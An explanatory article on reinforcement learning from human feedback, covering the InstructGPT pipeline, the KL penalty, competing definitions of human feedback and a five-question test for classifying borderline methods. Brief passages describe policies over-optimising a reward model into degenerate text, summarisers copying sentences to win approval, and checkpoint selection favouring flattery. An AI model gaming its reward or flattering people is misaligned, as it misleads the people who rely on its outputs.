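# What counts as human feedback in RLHF: how human judgements enter training, and how to classify the borderline methods

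## The three-stage RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model using people's judgements of its outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a faithful summary. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games, and applied it to language models from 2019. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF.

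*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the standard reference for RLHF. It describes the three-stage recipe OpenAI used to build the InstructGPT models. First, people write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people rank answers the model has generated, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. Finally, the first model generates new answers, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those the second model scores highly. Most later methods keep some of these stages and replace or drop others.

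### Base models, prompts and policies

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token from the ones before it. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common on the web. A model trained to follow instructions replies that the capital is Paris.

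The prompt, written $x$, is the text that goes into the model, and the response, $y$, is the text that comes out. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is a rule that gives each available action a probability. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters so that some responses become more probable and others less. All three stages either train the model or prepare for its training, and they differ in where the information about good responses comes from.

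### One prompt through the three stages

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model whose largest version has 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. One of the labellers' prompts defines "serendipity" as events turning out happily by chance and asks for a sentence containing the word. GPT-3 continued the prompt as if it were the start of a page of vocabulary exercises. It gave three more definitions of serendipity, each different from the one in the prompt and followed by the same instruction, but never wrote the requested sentence.

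The first stage is **supervised fine-tuning** (SFT). A labeller writes an answer to the prompt, called a demonstration. In this case, the labeller wrote that running into Margaret and meeting Tom "was a fortunate stroke of serendipity". SFT then raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the demonstration's earlier tokens. The calculation is the same as in the original training on web text, except that developers usually don't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens, so that it learns to write answers rather than questions. After training on many demonstrations for many prompts, the model replies to instructions in roughly the way the labellers did.

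Imitation is limited because a demonstration shows one acceptable answer, but does not show how much worse a different answer would be or which answers to avoid. According to Lambert, instruction tuning updates the model token by token towards a particular text, whereas the later stages work on whole responses and on what makes one better than another.

**Stage two: the reward model.** The fine-tuned model generates several responses to one prompt. The responses differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses at a time. They print no ranking for the serendipity prompt, but a labeller might put a natural sentence first, a sentence that misuses the word below it, and a bare repetition of the definition last. Each ranking breaks down into preference labels, which are judgements that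 one response to a prompt is better than another.

These labels train a reward model. The researchers took a copy of a fine-tuned language model and replaced the final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The reward model's purpose is to score responses that no person has read, because the next stage needs far more scores than labellers could supply.

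**Stage three: reinforcement learning.** In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Here the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. For each prompt, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy. No person judges anything during this loop, so the labellers' opinions reach the policy only through the reward model. The prompts in this stage carried no human labels and all came from customers of OpenAI's programming interface, so they would not have included a labeller-written prompt like the serendipity one.

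The training data in stage three is on-policy, meaning that the current policy generates it, so the data changes as the policy is updated. The model learns from its own attempts, including its characteristic mistakes, whereas in stage one it learned from text that somebody else wrote.

The algorithm that made the adjustments was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is designed to keep each update small. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so there is reason to take several training steps on each batch. But after the first step, the policy no longer matches the version that produced the batch, and a large step in the wrong direction can ruin the policy. PPO computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. It also uses another network, called a value function, to estimate the expected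 reward, so that a response counts as good when it earns more than the estimate.

The finished InstructGPT model responded to the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then giving an example about Lori, who moves to a new city and finds a marketing job by chance. Its answer is wordier than the labeller's and does not resemble it. One sample is weak evidence of quality, but in the wider comparison labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate, so the model probably had not just fitted the original group's tastes.

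### The objective and the KL penalty

A reward model is only an approximation of the people whose rankings it learned from. If a policy chases its score without restraint, it will find responses that score well and read badly. Lambert lists the symptoms of such runs, among them repeated text, sudden switches of language and plain nonsense. The usual restraint is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with it the objective of the third stage becomes:

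$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average reward $r$ over prompts from the dataset $D$ and responses from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, which for InstructGPT was the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\,[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and large when the policy favours responses the starting model would almost never produce.

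Suppose the policy is now ten times as likely to produce some response as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the response's reward falls by 0.23 with $\beta = 0.1$ and by 0.07 with $\beta = 0.03$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used both values, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied, and it holds the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores still mean something. In their experiments on writing style it also did part of the job that the labellers did not do: people judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. The same work states what the ideal solution looks like:

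$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy weights each response's probability under the starting model by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. A small $\beta$ concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, and a large one leaves the starting model almost unchanged. In both cases, human judgements act through the reward to adjust probabilities set by earlier training.

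PPO's own limit restrains each step relative to the policy that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty restrains the whole run relative to the starting model. According to Lambert, developers of language models often take only one step per batch, in which case PPO's limit has no effect and only the penalty restrains the model. For their main models, Ouyang and colleagues also added a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text well, because RLHF had lowered scores on some public language tests.

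### From video clips to chatbots

People had trained software agents by scoring their actions before, but only on simple tasks. Most later papers build on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). The researchers wanted to train behaviours that are hard to demonstrate but that a person can judge at a glance, such as the movements of a robot whose body is nothing like a human one. Asking a person to reward every action was impractical because the learning algorithms needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, the researchers had people compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, fitted a reward function to the choices, and used reinforcement learning to maximise that function. They asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than numerical scores in some domains, and the comparisons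 were just as useful for learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. New behaviours, including a backflip by a simulated robot, took about an hour of human time.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, using a reward model, PPO and a KL penalty. Their labellers picked the best of four continuations. After training on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases when the goal was cheerful text, and in 86% when it was vivid description. In summarisation, the trained models learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. The models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers still preferred their summaries to human-written ones. The instructions had told labellers to penalise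 inaccuracy but not copying, and the researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected a large new set of human comparisons and reported that their model's summaries beat the human-written references. With InstructGPT, OpenAI then extended the approach from single tasks to a wide range of instructions. It said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

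### Current recipes

Few developers now follow the 2022 recipe unchanged. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book treats RLHF as one component of post-training, which covers everything done to a model after its initial training on web text. He divides post-training methods into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the third group, a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or by running tests on code.

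Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, uses all three stages. It starts with about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek balanced the stages differently for its reasoning model R1. Most of the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, and reward models for general preferences came in only at the end, mixed with more reasoning problems.

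More recent recipes add distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or token probabilities of another. In the version Lambert describes, developers first train a set of specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then generates responses, and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Moonshot's Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Practice varies a good deal between laboratories, and the makers of the most complex models have not published their full procedures.

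People are involved in all of these recipes, though not always as judges. In the plain 2022 version, customers and labellers supplied the prompts, labellers wrote demonstrations and ranked responses, and researchers wrote the instructions that told labellers what to value. Ouyang and colleagues also used people's ratings to choose which finished model to release, but not to train it. In newer recipes, people also write answer keys and tests, while other models write many of the demonstrations. Which of these contributions count as human feedback, and which of the methods that use them should be called RLHF?

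## What "human feedback" and "RLHF" mean: definitions and a five-question test

Researchers agree that OpenAI used RLHF when it trained InstructGPT on labellers' rankings. They disagree about how much of that procedure a developer can drop and still call it RLHF, and about whether a written answer or a rule counts as feedback. The disagreement comes partly from the name's history. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues still used that older name in 2017, for work that most people now cite as the start of RLHF. The new name appeared around 2021. At first it also meant learning from comparisons, but its meaning widened as researchers tried other kinds of feedback.

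### Published definitions of RLHF

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the strictest definition. They reserve the name for methods that collect people's evaluations of a model's outputs, fit a reward model to them, and optimise the policy against it. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier notation, they describe the collection of feedback as:

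$$o_i \sim \pi, \qquad l_i = f(H, o_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is one or more outputs from the model, $H$ is the person, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise in the person's answer, and $l_i$ is the feedback, such as a choice between two responses. In this formula, the person only judges what the model has already produced, so Casper and colleagues treat demonstrations as an alternative to feedback, not a form of it.

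Casper and colleagues' definition of RLHF requires a reward model, and they expressly exclude methods that train a language model on people's written comments without one. They classify fine-tuning on curated responses as supervised learning, along with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their definition would also exclude an algorithm that took every reward directly from a person, even though "reinforcement learning from human feedback" describes it exactly.

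This boundary affects their conclusions. They call a problem with RLHF fundamental if solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. One problem they call fundamental is that a reward function represents a person's values poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, count some methods as RLHF even though they replace numerical reward with another criterion. Under this broader definition, a method could avoid the problem and still count as RLHF.

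Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF as approaches in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. They present this as their reading of current usage, since researchers have not settled the terms. This definition covers two older fields. In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare two stretches of behaviour, rank several, or state preferences between single states or actions. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, people rate part of the agent's experience in absolute terms, as good or bad or with a numerical score. The survey's table of feedback types lists all of these under RLHF and adds four that belong to neither older field: corrections, advice on which action to take, implicit feedback such as facial reactions, and natural language.

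The survey covers less ground than the definition. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on work that meets four criteria:

- Reward modelling: the method learns a reward model and uses it to train the policy.
- Human defined: human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. This leaves out methods in which people merely help an agent towards a goal that a programmer has already specified.
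- Interactive and online: people respond to the agent's behaviour as it learns. This leaves out imitation and other learning from demonstrations alone.
- Scalable and asynchronous: the agent does not have to wait for a person, and the person does not have to watch all the time.

These criteria determine which papers the survey covers, and they are narrower than its definition of RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge this for reward modelling by describing training a policy directly on human feedback as "RLHF without reward learning", a practice that was rare for years and then revived with language models. The requirement for online feedback also fits language models poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, language model developers often collect labels first and then train the policy. In such a run, nobody gives feedback on the policy while it learns, yet Kaufmann and colleagues count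 the fine-tuning of language models among RLHF's successes.

Lambert makes RLHF a subset of preference fine-tuning, but says the name has colloquially "become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". He connects this to ChatGPT, since RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023. His own usage is sometimes just as loose. He introduces RLHF as a three-step pipeline with a reward model and reinforcement learning, but he also calls rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique. In rejection sampling, a reward model picks the best of several responses and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on them, without reinforcement learning. He also lists Constitutional AI among the uses of RLHF. In this Anthropic method, a model judges responses against written principles and so supplies part of the feedback. If "RLHF" covers both cases, readers can't tell from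 the name alone whether a developer used reinforcement learning or how much of the judging people did.

### Kinds of human feedback

A definition of RLHF also needs a definition of feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues define a feedback type as a kind of interaction in which a person conveys some information about their preferences, which covers almost anything a person might do in front of a model. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers on how people give feedback to artificial agents and derives from them nine dimensions along which feedback varies. The right-hand column below applies these dimensions to the rankings that trained InstructGPT's reward model.

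| Dimension | Possible values | A labeller's ranking for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | evaluate, instruct, describe, or no intention to give feedback | evaluate |
| Expression | explicit or implicit | explicit |
| Engagement | on the person's own initiative, or on request | on request |
| Target relation | absolute, or relative to other targets | relative |
| Content level | particular behaviour, features of behaviour, or the context of the feedback | particular responses |
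| Target actuality | observed or hypothetical | observed |
| Temporal granularity | single step, segment, episode or entire behaviour | episode (a whole response) |
| Choice set size | binary, discrete or infinite | discrete |
| Exclusivity | only source of the learning signal, or one of several | only source of the reward model's training labels |

A demonstration differs from a ranking on several of these dimensions, but intent and target matter most here. Its intent is to instruct, and its target is hypothetical because the labeller writes an answer that the model has not given. Metz and colleagues still count demonstrations as feedback, along with written principles like those of Constitutional AI, which describe good behaviour in general. Their formalism makes this easy because it turns any feedback into a number attached to some behaviour, so a demonstration can be behaviour with the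 top score. Kaufmann and colleagues keep demonstrations separate, as a way to initialise a reward model that interactive feedback then refines.

Corrections are harder to classify, because someone who rewrites a model's answer both rejects one text and supplies another. Casper and colleagues describe training a reward model to prefer the corrected version to the original, which uses the rejection. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took over from an agent when it failed. The researchers trained on what the people did next, but did not directly use the fact that the people had stepped in. A correction can therefore serve as an evaluation, a demonstration or both, depending on which part of it the training uses.

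### Where the definitions conflict

Some of these conflicts are only about words. Kaufmann and colleagues would call training directly on preference labels a form of RLHF, and Casper and colleagues would not, but they do not disagree about how the training works. Other conflicts can mislead readers about the facts. If RLHF includes Constitutional AI, for example, readers can no longer assume from the name that people judged the outputs.

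Indirect dependence on people is too broad a criterion to justify the wider usage. Casper and colleagues correctly point out that AI feedback depends on people, since the judging models learned from human data and people write their prompts and decide how to use the results. But people also wrote the web text that base models learn from, so by this criterion every language model would be a product of human feedback.

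Definitions also conflict over what else may shape the objective. *Perspectives on the Social Impacts of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Liu, 2023) describes RLHF as giving an agent feedback from a human teacher in addition to a reward signal. Kaufmann and colleagues set aside work in which human feedback merely supplements a given objective. InstructGPT, which Liu cites as an example of RLHF, fits neither account neatly. Its reward came from a model of the labellers' rankings, so there was no separate reward for the feedback to supplement. But its objective also included a KL penalty and, in the main models, a term for predicting web text, neither of which came from human judgements of outputs. Later recipes, such as DeepSeek's for R1, combine different signals more explicitly.

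Metz and colleagues handle this better by treating exclusivity as varying from case to case. A training run can contain several signals, some from people and some not, so it makes more sense to classify each signal than to look for one label for the whole model.

### Five questions

Developers can also use the same feedback to train a model in different ways. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as alternative uses for people's selections, rankings and ratings. Suppose labellers rate 1,000 responses. A developer could fit a reward model to the ratings and run PPO, fine-tune the model on the 100 highest-rated responses, much as OpenAI did with its FeedME method, or turn the ratings into pairs for DPO. The labellers do the same work in each case, so all three methods use human feedback, and the developer's choice affects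 only whether the method is RLHF.

That is why the five-question test covers feedback and RLHF separately. The arrangement is this reference's own, but each question is based on a distinction from the work above.

1. Source: did a person make the judgement?
2. Object: is it about an output of the model in training, or of a predecessor?
3. Content: does it evaluate, or does it show what to do?
4. Route: how does it reach the weights, the internal parameters that training adjusts?
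5. Optimiser: does training update the policy by reward on its own samples?

Source, object and content bear on whether there is human feedback. Route and optimiser bear on whether the method is RLHF.

The source question is about who judged each output. If a person writes a rule and a model applies it to 10,000 responses, the model made those 10,000 judgements, even though the person's rule was important.

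The object question has to allow for feedback on a model's predecessors, or even the standard case would fail. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses from fine-tuned models, and the policy moved away from its fine-tuned starting point during reinforcement learning. Lambert notes a similar allowance in the term "on-policy", which preference-tuning researchers also apply to data from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model), such as the one before preference tuning began. When people judge the outputs of an unrelated model, their judgements are still human feedback, but on that other model. The new model may learn a good deal from them about what people like, but they do not identify its own characteristic mistakes. A clear description of the training would therefore name the model whose outputs people judged.

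In terms of content, feedback in the strict sense is an evaluation. An evaluation rates the model's attempt and leaves the model to find something better, while a demonstration supplies the better text. Metz and colleagues use the word more broadly, which is fine as long as the reader knows. Calling demonstrations "human input" and keeping "feedback" for evaluations preserves a difference that affects what a model can learn. Whether a correction counts as feedback depends on which part of it the training uses.

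A human judgement may reach the model's weights through a reward model, directly through the training loss, or through the choice of which examples to train on. Some judgements never reach the weights. The optimiser question separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning and from DPO, which in its basic form learns from preference pairs collected beforehand.

The answers lead to two senses of RLHF. In the narrow sense, RLHF means fitting a reward model to human judgements and training a policy against that model by reinforcement learning, which is close to Casper and colleagues' definition. In the broad sense, it means any training in which people's judgements of outputs set the objective, whatever the algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues require a reinforcement learning agent. The broad sense drops that requirement to match the looser usage that Lambert reports, but people must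 still do the judging.

The table applies the five questions to two familiar contributions and to three kinds of human input that are not feedback or never enter the training loss as feedback.

| What people do | Source | Object | Content | Route | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank responses (InstructGPT) | person | outputs of a predecessor | evaluates | reward model | reward on the policy's own samples |
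| Write demonstrations | person | no model output | shows what to do | imitation of the text | supervised fine-tuning |
| Write prompts | person, but no judgement | no model output | sets a task | input to training | depends on the method |
| Only evaluate a model | person | the model's outputs | evaluates | none | none |
| Choose between two finished checkpoints | person | outputs of both | evaluates | decides which weights to release | none |

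### Prompts, evaluations and the choice of a checkpoint

A prompt sets a task before there is any output to judge, so writing one is not feedback. In the formal model of Metz and colleagues, a prompt would be part of the process that selects which behaviour a person sees, and feedback is the value the person then assigns to that behaviour. The selection still matters, and Casper and colleagues want developers to disclose how they chose the examples for feedback so that outsiders can check whether those examples were representative. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, customers' prompts influenced which tasks the model was trained on, but the reward came from a model of the labellers' preferences.

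A prompt is harder to classify when it responds to something the model did. For example, a tester might see a model give dangerous medical advice and write ten prompts designed to provoke the same failure. Those prompts exist because the tester judged an output, but they contain no information about whether the model's new answers are good. That information has to come from a labeller's ranking or some other signal. If people do the ranking, the ranking is the human feedback.

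People also judge models without anyone intending to train on the results. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) extends "human feedback" beyond training to evaluation benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Under the five questions, these count as human feedback where people judge the model's outputs themselves. But the judgements are not used to update the weights, so this is not RLHF in either sense. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it gathered extensive human feedback on a model without having trained the model on any of it.

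If the developer keeps those ratings and later trains on them, the same feedback enters training. More often, evaluations influence training indirectly. For example, a team sees from an evaluation that the model is weak on legal questions and buys more legal text for the next version. The evaluators' judgements changed the team's plans but did not set the training objective. Calling this RLHF would stretch the term to cover most product development.

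Choosing a checkpoint is the hardest of these cases. Suppose a developer has two finished checkpoints from different training settings. Testers compare the checkpoints' answers blind, most prefer the second, and the developer releases it. This is human feedback, because people are evaluating the model's own outputs. Metz and colleagues even include feedback on an agent's entire behaviour. But the comparison didn't change either checkpoint's weights.

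One objection is that selection is a form of optimisation. Users receive the second set of weights because people preferred its answers, so human judgement helped determine the model they use. Casper and colleagues lend this some support by noting that a sampling strategy could replace the reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. One of their examples is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If choosing among responses can replace reinforcement learning, choosing among whole models might seem to be the same thing on a larger scale.

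The scale matters, though, because it limits how much information testers can convey. A choice between two checkpoints carries at most one bit, and a choice among 1,000 carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. A single ranking of nine responses can carry about 18 bits, because there are $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders. Developers train reward models on thousands of judgements. Best-of-$n$ sampling also makes a separate choice for each prompt, whereas testers choose one checkpoint for all prompts, so if they like its poems they must accept its arithmetic too. They can also choose only from what earlier training has produced.

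The objection is stronger when the selection is repeated. Suppose the developer trains ten variants of the winning checkpoint, asks people to pick the best, trains ten variants of that one, and continues for fifty rounds. This is an evolutionary search in which people do the selecting, so their judgements now steer the weights. It is RLHF in the broad sense but not the narrow one, because there is no reward model and people's choices need not supply a reward for reinforcement learning. There is no sharp line between one round and fifty, but a single choice at the end of training is not RLHF even in the broad sense, because the testers picked a result without setting the objective that produced it.

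Even a single choice between checkpoints can affect how the released model behaves. If the testers like flattery, the more flattering checkpoint is more likely to be chosen, although no reward in its training favoured flattery.

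## Demonstrations: human answers used as training targets

A labeller who writes a demonstration has usually seen only a prompt, so strictly speaking the text is human input but not feedback. Some researchers use "feedback" more broadly, and several methods published in 2024 turn demonstrations into something very like preference labels. How much of the disagreement is about terminology depends on how training uses the text.

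### The SFT loss

For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, supervised fine-tuning adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to reduce:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_{<t}$ stands for the demonstration's tokens before position $t$. A token that the policy predicts with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and one it predicts with probability 0.2 adds 1.61.

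At each position, the policy computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss raises the score of the demonstration's token in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Take the labeller's phrase "a fortunate stroke of serendipity", and suppose that after "fortunate" the policy gives "case" a probability of 0.5, "mistake" 0.3 and "stroke" 0.2. The gradient pushes the score of "stroke" up by 0.8, "case" down by 0.5 and "mistake" down by 0.3. It lowers "case" more than "mistake" because the policy gave "case" a higher probability, even though "case" would have been nearly as good as "stroke" and "mistake" would have spoiled the sentence.

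Over many demonstrations some of this evens out, since labellers will sometimes write "case" and almost never "mistake" in such a place. But the policy then learns how often people write something, which is only a rough guide to how bad the alternatives are. One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for training on human judgements is that the SFT objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. This objective also pulls the policy towards every demonstration, including poor ones.

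In the demonstration stage of InstructGPT's training, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and went through the data 16 times. The models were overfitting after the first pass, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes improved both their reward-model scores and people's ratings. The researchers chose the final SFT model by its reward-model score, so the labellers' rankings used to train the reward model influenced the choice of checkpoint, even though this stage trained only on demonstrations.

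Sun (2024) shows in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that minimising this loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the demonstrators' distribution of responses to the policy's. This divergence averages over the demonstrators' responses, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, which averages over the policy's. The policy therefore never continues its own text during SFT, and no demonstration shows it how to recover from its own mistakes. The averaging also pushes the policy to cover everything the demonstrators might write, which Sun thinks suits tasks with a narrow range of right answers better than open-ended ones.

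The loss is the same whether a person or a model wrote the target answer. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model soon after ChatGPT's release. Large sets of model-written answers now work best, but developers still need people for unfamiliar kinds of task, such as professional work in healthcare and law.

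### Imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in robotics would call SFT behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, where the learner copies what the demonstrator did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead involves finding a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then training a policy to maximise it. This helps because a reward function can score behaviour that nobody has demonstrated.

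Kaufmann and colleagues list several difficulties with learning from demonstrations. Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so demonstrations generally do not identify a single reward. The method needs people who can do the task well, and the learner struggles to outperform its demonstrators. People also often behave differently from how they would want a machine to behave.

Even plain SFT can produce a model that outperforms its demonstrators. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) used reward models to compare the quality of fine-tuned models' responses with that of their demonstrators. SFT exceeded the demonstrators' quality on a harmlessness task but fell short of it on a helpfulness task, where good responses vary more.

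### Are demonstrations feedback?

The first argument against counting demonstrations as feedback is that feedback responds to something, while a demonstration normally exists before the model has attempted the prompt. Metz and colleagues do count demonstrations as feedback, but they acknowledge this difference in their formalism. They assume that observed behaviour comes from the policy's own distribution, but don't assume this for demonstrations.

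Kaufmann and colleagues treat demonstrations and feedback as different things when they write that learning from demonstrations requires examples of the desired behaviour "instead of feedback". They also exclude imitation learning from their survey as neither interactive nor online, but this proves little about whether demonstrations are feedback, since it limits only what the survey covers.

Stiennon and colleagues made the same distinction when they named their models. They called some "supervised" and others "human feedback" models, although both kinds had trained on summaries written by people. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter human feedback model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The human feedback model had gone through SFT first, so the comparison measures what judgements add to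 demonstrations, not how well judgements would work alone.

The InstructGPT abstract describes the whole procedure, including demonstrations, as "fine-tuning with human feedback". It applies the term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" only to the later stage, which uses rankings. The abstract therefore supports calling demonstrations human feedback, but not calling SFT on them RLHF.

A more developed argument comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They wrote about robots, and argued that many kinds of human behaviour reveal a reward in the same way. In their model, a person picks an option $y^*$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$, and is more likely to pick options with a higher reward:

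$$P(y^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(y^*)}}{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses well and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best option. In a comparison, $\mathcal{C}$ contains the two responses on the screen, while in a demonstration it contains every response the person could have given. The general version also maps each option to robot behaviour, because a shove or a spoken instruction has no reward until the learner works out what behaviour it implies.

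Suppose there are only three possible responses, a good one with reward 2, a fair one with reward 1 and a poor one with reward 0, and that $\beta = 1$. The probability that a person demonstrates the good response is:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 0.665$$

If a labeller sees only the good and fair responses, the probability of preferring the good one is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.731$.

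The two observations give a learner different information. Suppose the first two rewards are known, but the third response's reward could be either 0 or 3. The probability of demonstrating the good response is 0.665 if that reward is 0 and about 0.245 if it is 3, so seeing the demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of 0 by about 2.7. The pairwise preference has probability 0.731 either way, so it gives no information about the third response. However, the demonstration does not show whether the fair or the poor response is worse, because swapping their rewards leaves its probability at 0.665.

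Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same point with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A person's choice between two routes that both reach the goal can show that they dislike the robot walking on the rug, but it shows nothing about the goal. A demonstrated route is also evidence that the person wants the robot to reach the goal, since they could have led it elsewhere. In their simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later. InstructGPT also uses demonstrations first and comparisons second.

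This model is closely related to SFT. The formula turns rewards into a probability distribution over responses, and a policy is already such a distribution. If the reward function can take any form, finding the one that makes the demonstrations most probable is equivalent to minimising the SFT loss. Inverse reinforcement learning has an advantage over SFT only when it adds further assumptions, such as a limit on the size of rewards or a penalty for leaving the starting model.

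The weak point, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes the options a labeller chose from when writing a demonstration. A labeller chooses among the answers that come to mind in the time available. If the learner assumes the labeller chose among all possible texts, it will treat every better answer the labeller didn't think of as one the labeller rejected. Stiennon and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Labellers preferred summaries from the study's largest model to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after adjusting for length. The human writers were Reddit users summarising their own posts, so their tastes may have differed from the labellers', but they had certainly not considered and rejected the model's summaries.

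The model is also too broad to define feedback. Jeon and colleagues apply it to a person who switches a robot off, and even to shoes lined up by a front door, since somebody must have wanted them that way. They are right that these are evidence about what people want, but so is the web text used to train every base model. A demonstration can reveal its writer's preferences without evaluating the model being trained.

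### Edits and answers written after a failure

Demonstrations are harder to distinguish from comparisons when the person has seen the model's answer. Jeon and colleagues describe two ways to interpret a person's improvement on a robot's behaviour. One treats the person's change as a choice among all the changes they could have made, which resembles a demonstration. The other treats the original and improved behaviours as the only two options, which makes the change a comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues also distinguish corrections, which people make afterwards, from interventions, which they make while the agent is acting. After a correction the learner has both versions, but after an intervention it can only estimate what the agent would have done next.

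A paid annotator who edits a draft makes a correction in this sense. Suppose the draft has 100 tokens and the annotator replaces a wrong date that takes up one token. If the developer uses the edited text as an SFT target, 99 of the 100 terms in the loss are for tokens the model wrote itself, and nothing marks the date as the correction. The developer could instead train the policy to prefer the edited text to the draft, which uses the annotator's judgement that the draft was worse, as SFT does not. The log-probabilities of the tokens before the date cancel because both versions share them, so the training signal comes from the date and whatever follows it.

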